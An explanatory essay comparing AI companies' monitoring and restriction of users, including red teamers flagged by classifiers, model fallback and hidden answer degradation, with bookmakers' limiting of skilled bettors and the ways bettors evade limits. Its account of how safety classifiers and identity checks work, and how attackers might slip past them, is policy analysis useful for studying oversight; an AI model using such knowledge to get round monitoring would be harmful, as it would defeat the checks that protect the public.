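# How AI companies restrict their most skilled users, and what that does to safety research

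## How AI companies monitor, limit and close accounts

Companies that sell access to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, monitor how customers use the models and restrict some customers. Restricting a customer means giving them less than others get, from a weaker answer to a closed account. The companies aim these measures at fraud, hacking, weapons work and other misuse, but some also affect people who do red teaming, which means trying to make a system fail or misbehave in order to find its flaws. A red teamer testing whether a model will help write ransomware has to ask it for ransomware, and the request reads the same as a criminal's. The two differ in what they do with the answer, which the company cannot see.

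Bookmakers have dealt with a similar problem for much longer. A bookmaker earns its money from customers who lose, so it may restrict customers whose bets suggest skill, even if they have broken no rule. It can close the account or cut the customer's stake factor (the fraction of the normal maximum bet that it allows them). The comparison is useful because both kinds of company judge customers by patterns of behavior, and expertise itself can produce a pattern that looks suspicious. Regulators have also had time to study betting restrictions and, in some places, to write rules for them. The harms differ, however, because a winning bettor costs the bookmaker money, while someone who misuses an AI model can hurt people who never dealt with the company.

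### What the rules forbid, and why

Customers agree to a contract, the terms of service, and to a usage policy that lists forbidden uses. Both companies' policies name methods that red teamers use. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, forbid "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards", alongside fraud and weapons development. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids intentionally bypassing the model's guardrails without prior authorization, for example by jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that the model drops its restrictions. Anthropic allows security research only on systems that the researcher owns or has permission to test. A bank's engineer may therefore use Claude to look for security flaws in the bank's own website, but needs Anthropic's permission to look for them in Claude.

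Other clauses are meant to prevent copying through distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the answers of an existing one and so cheaply acquires part of its ability. OpenAI forbids customers to use its models or their output to train substitutes, and it counts labels, scores and rankings as training material. Customers may still use the models and output for research, evaluation and benchmarking, but the ban applies if someone later uses the results of an evaluation for training. A researcher who publishes a large set of graded model answers may find it hard to tell whether the ban covers the publication.

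OpenAI's stated reason is that such training "can transfer capabilities without carrying those safeguards over". Commercial interest also plays a part. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) bar customers from using output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI", and Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) extend the ban to any competing product or service. A ban that wide is explained by a wish to keep rivals from building on the company's own product, not by worry about lost safeguards.

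Companies also restrict users to limit their own legal exposure. In the same terms, Anthropic prohibits conduct that it reasonably believes exposes it or others to liability or detriment, "including reputational harms". Taken literally, that could cover an accurate report of a dangerous flaw, although the clause doesn't single out research. Anthropic may also suspend access without notice, and it caps its liability to a consumer at the greater of $100 or six months' payments.

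The misuse that the companies cite is real. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam, very likely run from Cambodia, that used a cluster of ChatGPT accounts and one API account (an API lets other software send requests to a model). The scammers lured Indonesian men to a fake dating service and pressed them for ever larger payments. OpenAI estimated that they were likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month. Its main evidence was what the scammers had typed, including status reports that gave each victim a "kill" value, the sum they hoped to extract at the end. OpenAI could not verify the amounts. But it would have had little evidence of the scam without reading the conversations, and this is the companies' best argument for monitoring.

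### From a request to a penalty

Enforcement usually starts with a classifier, an automated system that sorts requests or accounts into categories such as allowed and suspicious. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes the company's classifiers as Claude models prompted or specially trained for the job, and says several can run at once, each checking for one kind of harm. According to *Transparency & content moderation*, OpenAI's tools also include blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal material. A company can tune a classifier to catch more attacks if it accepts more false positives, which are harmless requests or users flagged as harmful. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier Fallback & Billing*, call the checks on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model "deliberately conservative".

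A company can rarely judge a user from a single request, so account-level monitoring looks at the pattern of activity across an account or linked accounts. This requires stored logs. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that sophisticated attackers spread their work over many sessions and accounts, so a system that checked each exchange and then discarded it would miss them. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it began keeping logs for 30 days even for business customers who had arranged for it to keep none. It already retained consumers' conversations. It has since exempted some of those businesses while it prepares a system that stores the logs in the customer's own cloud.

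Anthropic searches logs for certain kinds of misuse by summarizing individual interactions and then analyzing the summaries together. This can expose an influence campaign whose messages each look innocent. It can also make a researcher look more like an attacker, because red teamers routinely send many variants of one forbidden question, and these look more like a determined attack together than they do individually.

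Investigators also link accounts to one another. OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026), a case study of a propaganda operation, describes a cluster of accounts whose users wrote in Simplified Chinese, connected through VPNs (services that hide a user's location) and repeatedly used the vocabulary of China's public security system. OpenAI judged the cluster likely to be of Chinese origin but could not establish which institution the operators worked for. Some of these signals are weak by themselves, and a research group that runs the same test from several accounts behind a VPN would show a few of them too. Anthropic separately forbids using multiple accounts to avoid detection or get around a ban.

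Many people may send requests through one API customer's account. In *Safety checks*, OpenAI asks developers to attach a "safety identifier", a stable code for each end user, so that it can block one person without blocking the rest. If an organization has not done this, suspicious activity can cause the whole organization to lose access temporarily, according to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*. A university laboratory with a single API account could lose access in the same way because of one member's red teaming.

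AI companies may ask users to verify their identity. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says that users must show a physical government photo ID to their phone's camera and may have to take a live selfie. Those acting for an organization must also supply its legal name, address and registration number. An outside firm, Persona, holds the images, and Anthropic can consult them, for example when it reviews an appeal. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says that the company may ask for government ID and makes no exceptions. Anthropic does not accept student cards or employee badges, so the basic check for an individual establishes a legal name but not where the person works or what the work is for. To learn about a user's work, both companies run separate vetted-access programs, which apply fewer safeguards to users whose identity and purpose the company has checked.

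Human review, when it happens, follows the automated flag. Under OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which deals with violence, trained staff read the flagged exchange along with the surrounding conversation and the user's earlier behavior, because automated systems can raise an alarm "without fully capturing intent or nuance". More generally, OpenAI says only that staff "may review flagged content". In cybersecurity cases, it may limit access first and review the activity while the limit is in place. Anthropic also considers human review useful for clearing false positives, but its new system for large businesses sends flags to the customer's own staff. A bank's employees will therefore judge whether an alarm makes sense, while an independent researcher depends on the AI company's reviewers.

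### The sanctions in order

The mildest sanction is a refusal. Either the model declines, because its developer trained it to, or a classifier blocks the answer. For biology and cybersecurity requests, OpenAI may first delay the response while it runs another check (*Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*). Both companies tell users that a block does not by itself mean they have violated a policy. OpenAI advises blocked users to narrow the request, aim for a defensive outcome and leave out unnecessary exploit details. This is sensible advice for a programmer fixing a bug, but it does not help someone testing whether the model will provide the exploit.

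The next measure is fallback, in which the company passes a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. In a visible fallback, the user learns of the switch. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that after a fallback on Claude Opus 5, the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user changes it back, and may fall back again if the original request is still in the conversation. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) describes visible fallback in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, as of April 2026. Requests that looked like suspicious cyber activity went to the older GPT-5.2, with a notice on the screen and the model's name in the response log. After repeated flags, OpenAI could reroute every request from the account. A researcher who runs thousands of automated tests and never checks the model name in the log will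 attribute the older model's answers to the newer one.

Hidden degradation means deliberately giving a user worse answers without saying so. The programmer Simon Willison reported that Anthropic adopted such a measure for some requests about AI development, then made it visible after an outcry. Response steering is a related technique with wider uses. If a classifier flags a request as possible spam or malware, Anthropic can change the answer by adding instructions to the system prompt, the background text that guides the model. The result may be an open refusal, which misleads nobody. Anthropic's earlier usage policy reserved a right to "block or modify model outputs". ConductAtlas' *Safeguards Team Monitoring and Enforcement*, an entry in a policy tracker, interprets this as permission for silent changes. The current wording is "block or limit". Whether changes are disclosed matters for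 research because users cannot appeal against a penalty they do not know about, and testers who receive secretly weakened answers will unknowingly report wrong measurements.

Some sanctions persist across an account's requests. Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* provides for "enhanced safety filters", which make detection more sensitive for users who repeatedly violate the rules, until they have gone a while with few or no violations. Two people can therefore send the same prompt and get different results. A red teamer whose account has been flagged many times may be testing the more sensitive filters, and so overestimate how well the service protects against a new user.

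A warning is the first step that puts the account at risk. OpenAI tells the user that some activity may conflict with its rules and that continued violations may lead to closure. Anthropic bases warnings to API customers on the amount of violating activity across the entire account, according to its *Safeguards warnings and appeals*. A test that sends harmful prompts in bulk could therefore easily trigger one.

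Suspension and closure are usually the last steps. Under the procedure OpenAI introduced with GPT-5, an organization that repeatedly reaches high risk levels receives an error and a warning email. It loses access to the model if the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days. In high-confidence cases, OpenAI blocks the individual safety identifier, and it currently has no way to unblock one. Either company can skip steps. When OpenAI's reviewers find a bannable offense, the company aims to revoke access immediately and may also ban the person's other accounts.

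The user can then appeal. OpenAI users follow the link in the notification email and explain why they think the decision was a mistake. OpenAI asks for account details and relevant information about the activity, and does not guarantee that it will restore the account. Some users may not know why OpenAI acted. Its help page refers people to the reason in their notice, but in its moderation statement OpenAI says only that it "may notify you with details and reasons". A banned Claude user logs in with the closed account and fills out a form. Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans on appeal in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting*. In the meantime the user can request an export of their data, but Anthropic may withhold part of it depending on the violation. This can affect red teamers, whose research data may be the conversations that caused the ban.

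### Why most flags can be wrong

A fairly accurate classifier can still flag mostly the wrong people. In an invented example, a service has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 100 are malicious and 400 belong to researchers who test the model. The classifier flags 90% of the malicious accounts, 60% of the researchers and 0.05% of everyone else.

| Group (invented figures) | Accounts | Rate of flagging | Flagged accounts | Share of all flags |
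|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 100 | 90% | 90 | 11% |
| Researchers | 400 | 60% | 240 | 29% |
| Everyone else | 999,500 | 0.05% | about 500 | 60% |
| Total | 1,000,000 | | about 830 | 100% |

The classifier's precision, the share of flagged accounts that really are malicious, is 90 divided by 830, or about 11%. Precision is low because the base rate of malicious accounts is only one in 10,000. Ordinary accounts outnumber malicious ones so heavily that wrongly flagging one in 2,000 of them produces more flags than there are malicious accounts.

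A flagged account is still about a thousand times more likely to be malicious than an average one (11% compared with 0.01%). That justifies a closer look, but not automatic closure. Staff could read 830 cases, but at the same rates a service with 500 million accounts would generate 415,000, and the temptation to skip reading them would be greater.

Suppose engineers improve the classifier so that it flags only 0.005% of ordinary accounts. The number of ordinary accounts flagged drops from 500 to 50, the total falls to 380, and precision rises to 24%. Ordinary customers benefit, and a company that looked only at precision would count this as a success. But the classifier still flags 240 researchers, who now make up 63% of all flags. To help them, the classifier would have to tell them apart from attackers, which is hard to do from the text of their requests. If the company simply raises the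 threshold for a flag, it will probably miss more attackers too.

Checks on identity and purpose add information that the text lacks. Suppose 300 of the 400 researchers pass such a check and the company stops flagging them for approved work. The classifier then flags 60 of the remaining 100, so researchers' share of all flags falls from 29% to 9%. If the company also uses the better classifier, the total falls to 200 flags, 45% of them for attackers. The benefit depends on keeping attackers out of the scheme. If ten of the 100 attackers got through with a stolen identity or a good cover story, the company would flag 81 attackers instead of 90, and those ten would be working with fewer safeguards than before. The 100 researchers outside the scheme, perhaps students without an institution or people unwilling to show a passport to a contractor, would still have a 60% chance of being flagged.

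## How bookmakers identify and limit winning customers

Betting regulators have published real figures on how often bookmakers restrict customers, and the British data cover nearly 15 million accounts.

### Why an informed customer is expensive

A bookmaker offers odds on each outcome of an event. Decimal odds of 3.00 mean that a winning £1 bet returns £3, including the stake. Odds are fair if they equal 1 divided by the probability of the outcome, so 3.00 is fair for something that happens one time in three. Bookmakers earn their margin by offering slightly lower odds. *Beating the bookies with their own numbers* (Kaunitz, Zhong and Kreiner, 2017) compares this with American roulette, where red comes up 18 times in 38. Fair odds would be 2.11, but the casino pays 2.00, so it keeps about 5 cents of each dollar bet on average.

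In roulette the wheel fixes the probabilities, but a bookmaker has to estimate them and can be wrong. A customer's expected profit on a £1 bet is the true probability multiplied by the decimal odds, minus 1. Suppose a bookmaker estimates that a team has a 32% chance of winning and offers odds of 3.00. If the estimate is right, customers lose 4p per £1 on average (0.32 × 3.00 − 1 = −0.04). If the true chance is 36%, they gain 8p. A casual customer who backs the team out of loyalty gains too, but makes many other bets at bad prices. An expert bets only when the price is good, so the bookmaker's usual margin gives no protection against experts.

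*Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023) gives a simple model in which a bookmaker sets one price for betting on a team and another for betting against it. Customers bet if their own estimate of the team's chances lies outside the gap between the two prices, and they bet more the further outside it lies. A wider gap earns the bookmaker more per bet but attracts fewer bets. Real bookmakers usually predict results better than their customers, and they set prices to exploit customers' biases. A customer who predicts better than the bookmaker can exploit the bookmaker's errors instead. The bookmaker could protect itself by widening the gap, but everyone would then get worse prices, which is probably the best commercial argument for restricting individuals instead.

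Some odds are too generous even when the bookmaker's estimate is sound. *Optimal Bookmaking* (2019) explains that a bookmaker would ideally collect enough money to pay the winners and keep a profit whatever the result. If too much money arrives on one side, the bookmaker may offer better odds on the other side to attract bets. Bookmakers also offer high odds to win customers from competitors. They can afford this while casual customers bet small amounts, but an expert will look for these odds and bet as much as possible.

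### The signals

To identify winning customers, bookmakers mainly compare the odds a customer took with the final odds before the event, known as the closing line. The closing odds reflect late news and other people's bets, so they are usually the best available estimate of an outcome's probability. If a customer bets at 3.00 and the odds close at 2.70, the customer beat the closing odds by about 11% (3.00 / 2.70 = 1.11). The expected profit is smaller because the closing odds still include the bookmaker's margin. If the true chance of winning is 36%, the expected profit is 8% of the stake (3.00 × 0.36 = 1.08).

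A customer who beats the closing line once may be lucky, but one who does it week after week probably knows something. The bookmaker can spot this pattern long before the customer has won much. *Cats, Mice, Handicappers, Touts, And Sportsbooks* (Edelstein, 2025) quotes Rex Beyers, a veteran bookmaker, as saying that what matters in the short term "isn't winning a bet, but it's beating the number". *Talking Horses* (Wood, 2023) reports that a few bets at better than the starting price, horse racing's version of the closing line, can get an account flagged even if they all lose.

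The strongest evidence comes from Massachusetts, where the state regulator asked licensed bookmakers for the stake factors and closing-line records of customers whose limits differed from the default. According to a staff memo in the Massachusetts Gaming Commission's *Notice of Meeting and Agenda* (2025), customers who consistently beat the closing line were more likely to have lower limits, and those who did not were more likely to have higher ones. Customers with raised limits were also far more likely to be VIPs. The memo gives no figure for how strong the relationship was, so it is unclear how many skilled customers bookmakers missed and how many unskilled ones they restricted by mistake.

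Bookmakers deny that they punish success. Vixio's *Operators Explain Wagering Limits To Massachusetts Regulators* quotes an executive, Ken Fuchs, who told the same regulator, "We're not banning customers for beating us". His statement covers only bans, but the memo dealt with limits, and its findings suggest that skill affects how much a customer may bet.

The evidence for other signals is weaker, and much of it comes from people in the industry. Skaynews' *Sportsbooks use limits to restrict sharp bettors* describes professionals, or "sharps", as betting early, before the odds have settled, and staking as much as they can. Track360's *Sportsbook Bet Limiting and Sharp-Player Liability*, a software supplier's blog post, adds sudden increases in stake and a preference for markets where the bookmaker's margin is low. Casual customers tend to like parlays, combined bets that pay only if every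 part wins and that carry a high margin, so a customer who never places them stands out. The supplier's software combines such signals into a score, which determines the stake factor. In the post's example, a new customer's factor falls to 0.04 by the third day.

Bonus use can also help bookmakers identify these customers. Someone who bets only when there is a bonus, and bets on the opposite outcome elsewhere, can keep much of the bonus at little risk. This takes no knowledge of sport, but it still costs the bookmaker money. Track360 lists identical stakes on opposite outcomes as a sign of professional betting.

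Bookmakers also look for links between accounts. Identical bets or a shared device, address or bank card may suggest that one person controls several accounts. Beyers said that a new seller of betting tips would go unnoticed, even with an excellent record, until the same accounts began making the same bets. The bookmaker would then check whether the customers were in the same state and bet at the same moment. Right Angle Sports, a tipping service, has responded by texting its subscribers a bet to prepare, which may be a decoy, and then telling them when to submit it. Subscribers may have one to ten seconds before the odds change. Some bookmakers subscribe to tipping services themselves, as Beyers's staff did in Costa Rica around 2010.

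A customer who only follows good tips can therefore look like an expert. Beyers described writing a note on such an account so that colleagues would react to the copied bets but not to the customer's own. This is more precise than applying one stake factor to the whole account, but it takes staff time.

### Stake factors and the British data

If the normal maximum bet on a match is £100, a customer with a stake factor of 0.1 can bet up to £10, and one with a factor of 0.01 can bet up to £1. The limit only affects customers who want to bet more than it allows, so someone who usually bets £5 would never notice a factor of 0.1.

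In early 2025 the Gambling Commission, which regulates betting in Britain, asked some of the largest online bookmakers about the restrictions they had placed on accounts in 2024. Its chief executive, Andrew Rhodes, reported in *Commercial restrictions by betting operators in the UK* (2025) that the bookmakers had restricted 643,779 of 14,923,840 active accounts, or 4.31%. These were commercial restrictions, which the law firm Wiggin's *As the Commission focuses on account restrictions, caution is needed* distinguishes from limits meant to prevent money laundering or gambling harm.

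| Restriction | Share of restricted accounts | Share of all active accounts | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced stake factor | 62.17% | 2.68% | 400,000 |
| Account closed | 51.69% | 2.23% | 333,000 |
| Betting withdrawn but account not closed | 19.15% | 0.83% | 123,000 |
| Barred from certain markets | 5.72% | 0.25% | 37,000 |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a bookmaker can restrict one account in several ways. The shares for reduced stake factors and closures add up to 114%, so at least 14% of the restricted accounts had both. Rhodes inferred that bookmakers often cut a customer's stakes before closing the account. But practice varied widely. Some bookmakers used stake factors almost exclusively, and several said they never closed accounts for commercial reasons.

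Most of the stake factors were severe:

| Maximum stake, as a share of the normal maximum | Share of accounts with a reduced stake factor |
|---|---|
| 90% to just under 100% | 6.04% |
| 50% to 89% | 7.50% |
| 10% to 49% | 29.43% |
| 1% to 9% | 36.22% |
| Above 0% and up to 1% | 22.41% |

These percentages add up to 101.6%, so the bands overlap slightly or contain a small error. Still, well over half of these customers could bet less than a tenth of the normal maximum. Racing Post's *Staking restrictions and account closures* described the limits as shares of the customer's desired stake, which overstates the effect for anyone who wanted to bet far below the maximum.

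In Massachusetts, bookmakers had limited an average of 0.64% of accounts in December 2024. The fairest British comparison is the 2.68% of accounts with a reduced stake factor, although Britain counted only active accounts and Massachusetts counted registered customers. About 70% of limited customers there could bet less than a quarter of the default limit, including 12.7% who could bet less than 1% of it.

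The restrictions also tended to last. When the Massachusetts regulator compared the same accounts about six months apart, most stake factors had not changed, even where the customer's closing-line record had changed substantially. A customer limited after a lucky run may therefore stay limited after the luck ends.

### What profit reveals about skill

The Commission also asked which accounts had made a profit over their lifetime, counting only settled bets. Bookmakers reported a profit for 46.78% of restricted accounts and 25.42% of all active accounts. If both percentages refer to the same set of accounts as the totals, they imply the following numbers:

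| Lifetime result | Active accounts | Restricted accounts | Share restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| In profit | 3.79 million | 301,000 | 7.9% |
| Not in profit | 11.13 million | 343,000 | 3.1% |

Profitable accounts were about two and a half times as likely as other accounts to be restricted. Yet more than 92% of profitable accounts had no restrictions, and 53% of restricted accounts were not in profit. *The Better You Bet, The Sooner You're Gone* (Edelstein, 2025) concluded from the same data that a customer who starts winning will probably face limits. The figures don't support that conclusion for winners in general. It may well be true of skilled customers with large stakes, but the data don't separate them from people who won one lucky bet and stopped.

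Profit is a poor measure of skill, mainly because of luck. A customer who bets the same amount each time at odds of 1.90 on outcomes with a 50% chance loses 5% on average, but still has a 38% chance of being in profit after 10 bets. An expert who finds outcomes with a 55% chance at the same odds gains 4.5% on average, but has only a 50% chance of being in profit after 10 bets. After 100 bets, their chances of being in profit are about 31% and 69%, and after 1,000 bets they are about 5% and 93%. A bookmaker that waited for results would pay the expert for a long time before it could be confident that the expert was skilled, so bookmakers prefer to look at the closing line.

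Profit at one bookmaker can also be misleading because customers spread their bets. Someone who covers both outcomes of a match with two bookmakers can guarantee an overall profit while losing at one of them. This may explain some of the losing accounts that bookmakers restricted, though the Commission's data do not include reasons. An executive from the bookmaker Fanatics told the Massachusetts regulator in 2024 that nearly half of its limited customers were losing money when it limited them, because the company looks at how people bet, not at their results. This is consistent with the British figures, and it means a bookmaker can restrict someone who has not yet cost it money because it predicts that they will.

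Surveys of bettors suggest that the restriction rate is much higher than 4%. Racing Post's *Betting account restrictions on the rise*, published in January 2025, reported on a survey of almost 10,000 people. Of these, 31.9% said that a bookmaker had restricted at least one of their accounts in the past 12 months, up from 25.6% in 2023. Including older restrictions, the share was 43.6%. One respondent, Andi Peters, estimated that restrictions had cut his betting to around 5% of its level ten years earlier. He could not understand why a bookmaker would refuse him a bet on a golfer at advertised odds but accept the same bet from his wife.

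Much of the gap could arise because the Commission counted accounts, while the newspaper counted people, who often have several accounts. If each account had an independent 4.31% chance of restriction, a person with five accounts would have about a 20% chance of at least one restriction, and a person with nine about 33%. In practice, restrictions are not independent, because the same behavior tends to alarm several bookmakers, so the chance for an average customer with nine accounts is probably lower. But people who answer a racing newspaper's survey are keener than average bettors, and those with a grievance may be more likely to respond. Some may also have reported limits that followed checks on whether they could afford to gamble, which the Commission left out. The survey is better evidence of what committed bettors experience than of how often bookmakers restrict the public.

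### An experiment that ended in restrictions

Kaunitz and colleagues tested whether anyone could consistently beat football bookmakers. They assumed that the average odds across up to 32 bookmakers gave a good estimate of the true probability, and looked for a bookmaker whose odds were unusually high, rather than trying to predict matches better than the bookmakers did.

They converted the average odds into a probability, subtracted 0.05, mainly to allow for the bookmakers' margin, and converted the result back into odds. They bet if any bookmaker offered more than that. Average odds of 2.00, for example, give a probability of 0.50. Subtracting 0.05 leaves 0.45, so they would bet at any odds above 2.22.

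The researchers first simulated the rule on the closing odds of 479,440 matches from 2005 to 2015. It selected 56,435 bets and returned 3.5%, while random bets at the best available odds lost 3.3%. This test somewhat overstated the rule's performance, because the researchers had chosen the figure of 0.05 after trying several values in the simulation. They then collected odds for 31,074 later matches between one and five hours before the start. The rule selected 6,994 bets and returned 9.9%, against 0.2% for random betting. Tuning is a less likely explanation for this result, because the matches were new. But the simulation assumed that the researchers could bet at all the odds they saw, and when they checked bookmakers' sites by hand, about 30% of the odds had already changed.

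After practicing with 407 imaginary bets, which returned 5.5%, they began betting real money in April 2016. Over five months they placed 265 bets and made $957.50. They reported a return of 8.5%, although at their stated $50 per bet it would be 7.2%. Bookmakers cut some of their bets, so the stake may have averaged about $42.50, which would give the higher figure. The real bets were too few to prove much by themselves, and even with the imaginary bets included, random betting would have done as well about one time in 11 (p = 0.089). The evidence that the strategy works therefore comes mostly from the simulations.

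Within months of the first real bet, bookmakers began to limit the researchers' accounts. Some required a manual check before accepting a bet. Others accepted only stakes below $50 or refused bets altogether. Sportingbet allowed at most $1.25 on one bet, Betway $10.45, Interwetten $11.11 and William Hill about $24. The researchers had followed the bookmakers' rules and made less than $1,000 in total, so the companies were probably reacting more to the pattern of bets than to the money they had lost.

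The limits also damaged the experiment. Bookmakers were unlikely to choose at random which bets to refuse, so the bets they accepted no longer gave a fair test of the strategy, and the researchers stopped. They had made all their data and code public, which a professional gambler would be very unlikely to do, but their betting looked no different from a professional's. They then accused the industry of discriminating against successful customers and urged governments either to stop the practice or to make bookmakers admit to it.

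### Bookmakers that accept winners

Some bookmakers take bets from experts. Edelstein names Circa and Prime in the United States, which publish their limits and honor them whether a customer wins or loses. According to Skaynews, Circa offers the same high limits regardless of skill.

They can afford to because an expert's bet contains information. In the earlier example, a bookmaker offers 3.00 on a team with a true chance of 36%. If an expert bets £1,000, the bookmaker expects to lose £80. Suppose it then cuts the odds to 2.70, and casual customers bet £10,000 on the same team. It expects to make £280 on their bets, instead of losing £800 at the old odds. The expert's bet cost the bookmaker £80 but improved its expected result on the casual bets by £1,080. In practice the gain would be smaller, since lower odds attract fewer bets, and there would be none if nobody else wanted to back the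 team.

This approach still requires the bookmaker to judge its customers. If it cut its odds after every large bet, wealthy amateurs could push them in the wrong direction. Beyers said that bookmakers should be "ready to move" the odds when a known follower of expert tips bets first, but need not react much when that person bets on their own ideas. Another bookmaker would use the same customer profile to cut the person's stakes, but this approach uses it to correct the odds, much as an AI company can use a red teamer's findings to repair a model.

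Betting exchanges such as Betfair have little reason to care who wins, because their customers bet against one another and the exchange normally earns a commission. Experts' profits come from other customers. Dustin Gouker, a consultant to the Massachusetts regulator, favored more competition of this kind. *Some Massachusetts Bettors Are Being Limited* (Dorson, 2025) reported his advice that admitting exchanges, prediction markets and bookmakers that welcome experts would be the "best solution" to limiting.

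Most online bookmakers still screen out winners. One likely reason is that odds are public, so a bookmaker can let a competitor take experts' bets and then copy the corrected prices, without paying the experts itself. Another is the number of bets on offer. Pricing them all carefully would cost much more than limiting the few people who find the mistakes. Adam Levitan, whose company sells tips on individual players' performance, said that bookmakers may post thousands of lines in a week and that his staff examine every one to find the best 20 or 30.

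Some companies also regard experts as the wrong customers. Jason Robins, the chief executive of the bookmaker DraftKings, told investors in 2021 that betting was entertainment and that people who do it for profit "are not the players we want". Robins later said he had meant true professionals. By contrast, CBS News reported in *Online betting companies lavish losers with rewards while capping winners* (2026) that betting companies were offering extravagant perks to customers losing large sums.

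### Getting around the limits

Restricted bettors can ask someone else to bet for them. In *Alan David Solomon v Alan Spence*, a High Court case in London about gambling debts, the judge, Stuart Isaacs (2026), found that Solomon had regularly placed bets for successful gamblers whom bookmakers no longer wanted as customers. Solomon opened bank accounts under false names and bet in cash to make it hard for bookmakers to identify who was behind the winning bets.

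Solomon later began passing bets to Spence, a wealthy racehorse owner, to place with bookmakers. By Solomon's account, more than 90% of them were for one professional gambler who specialized in darts and tennis. Spence told the court that the purpose was to disguise bets that bookmakers would have refused. Solomon said Spence had proposed the arrangement to increase his own turnover with his bookmakers. But Spence had secretly kept most or all of the bets himself instead of placing them, so he owed the winnings on any that won.

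The judge heard both men cross-examined and had their messages and spreadsheets, so the case is much stronger evidence than an anonymous interview. It shows that this kind of evasion happens and can go on for years. But it concerns one small network, and both men had frequently deceived each other and third parties, so it doesn't show how common the practice is.

Reports from the United States describe similar methods. In an article on Yardbarker, the Las Vegas bookmaker Robert Walker recalled that experts used to have casinos' VIP customers act as "beards", placing bets for them. Online, some restricted bettors use other people's accounts or open new ones and "prime" them by first betting as a casual customer would. Walker said a few bad parlays might persuade a bookmaker to wait before treating a customer as an expert. Priming costs the bettor some money, but it makes a bookmaker's early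 signals less reliable. The bookmaker then has more reason to search for links between accounts, including those of couples and housemates who have done nothing wrong.

There is less evidence that restrictions drive winning customers to unlicensed bookmakers. Edelstein writes that some go to offshore sites, but gives no figures. Rhodes lists a shift to illegal operators among the risks the British regulator needs to understand. He also lists the use of multiple accounts, which undermines checks meant to prevent crime and protect customers, but he does not estimate how many people have done either.

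In the court case, Spence did move to unlicensed betting, but for a different reason. Licensed bookmakers had closed his accounts because they thought he was gambling irresponsibly. He turned to Solomon, who had no license and was not under the same constraint. By the judge's figures, Spence's unpaid losses on those bets came to about £582,000.

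## Rules that require bookmakers to take bets or give notice

Wiggin notes that British bookmakers may turn customers away for commercial reasons as long as they don't discriminate on a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Success at gambling is not a protected characteristic. Authorities elsewhere have intervened more. Australian racing bodies make bookmakers accept bets up to a set size, Massachusetts makes them explain their limits, and New Jersey's highest court stopped casinos from banning skilled blackjack players.

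### Britain: free bets and little else

The clearest British protection for restricted customers covers free-bet promotions. A bookmaker might offer a £20 free bet to anyone who first places four £10 bets on football. Once a customer has placed one of those qualifying bets, the Gambling Commission's *Free bets and account restrictions (in relation to sports betting)* bars the bookmaker from enforcing a restriction that would cost the customer any of the free bet's value or make the remaining qualifying bets materially harder to place.

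Suppose the normal maximum is £50 and the bookmaker cuts the customer's stake factor to 0.1 after the second bet. The customer could then stake only £5, too little to qualify, so the bookmaker would have to accept the last two £10 bets. The regulator gives a similar example, in which a stake factor keeps someone from placing their remaining bets on the most popular parts of a major football market.

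The protection applies to people who began qualifying before the bookmaker told them they were restricted. A bookmaker that restricts someone without telling them therefore can't use the restriction to withhold the free bet later, which gives it a small incentive to notify people promptly. In the notice, the bookmaker must also explain that the offer still stands and how to claim it. After the promotion ends, the bookmaker may limit the customer as severely as it likes.

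When the regulator published its restriction data in 2025, it said it did not intend to intervene in how bookmakers manage their commercial risks, but it planned to discuss with them how they could better explain "how, when and why" they restrict accounts. Wiggin expected strong resistance to any duty to give reasons, and argued that withholding them is not unfair if the bookmaker has already warned customers that it might restrict them.

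There is little sign of action since then. None of the Gambling Commission's *Blog posts* from June to November 2026 is devoted to commercial restrictions. The regulator has published research on what draws people to illegal sites, one of the risks that Rhodes had linked to restrictions. It also changed its license condition on fair terms in April 2026, but according to Birmingham Newsroom's *UK Gambling Commission Regulations 2026*, this only updated references to consumer law. SBC News' *UKGC seeks fair spotlight on commercial restrictions* reports that bookmakers in France and Spain, unlike those in Britain, may not impose stake limits on individual customers.

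### Australia: a minimum bet

Australian racing bodies have a power that the British regulator lacks. Bookmakers need a racing body's approval to use its race fields (the lists of runners), and they pay fees for that use. The racing body can make it a condition of approval that bookmakers accept bets up to a set limit. Because the fees depend partly on turnover, it also has a financial reason to want bookmakers to accept more bets.

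Racing NSW, which governs thoroughbred racing in New South Wales, introduced its minimum bet rule in September 2014. SBC News' *Australian Wagering Council hits out at Racing NSW over minimum bet rules* (2014) reported that the bookmakers' trade group had asked for a freeze and complained that its members learned of the plan from a press release. Some online bookmakers refused to fully support the rule, so the state government backed it with a regulation. The NSW Government's *Deputy Premier and Minister for Racing Media Release* noted that bookmakers at the racecourse already had to follow the same rule.

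According to Racing NSW's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2017), larger bookmakers had to let a customer win up to A$2,000 on a metropolitan race and A$1,000 on any other. Bookmakers with less than A$5 million in turnover on the state's thoroughbred races had to let a customer win up to A$1,000 on any race. GRNSW's *Minimum Bet Limits (MBL)* (2025), which covers greyhound racing in the same state, sets its threshold at A$3 million but places some obligation on every bookmaker.

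The limit applies to what the customer can win, not to the stake, as the WA Government's *Minimum bet limits* explains for Western Australia. The largest stake a bookmaker must accept is the limit divided by the decimal odds minus 1. In Queensland, for example, bookmakers away from the racecourse have had to risk losing up to A$1,000 on a win bet on any metropolitan harness or greyhound race since July 1, 2025, according to Racing Queensland's *RQ updates Minimum Bet Limits conditions* (2025).

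| Displayed odds | Stake the bookmaker must accept |
|---|---|
| 1.50 | A$2,000 |
| 3.00 | A$500 |
| 5.00 | A$250 |
| 11.00 | A$100 |
| 51.00 | A$20 |

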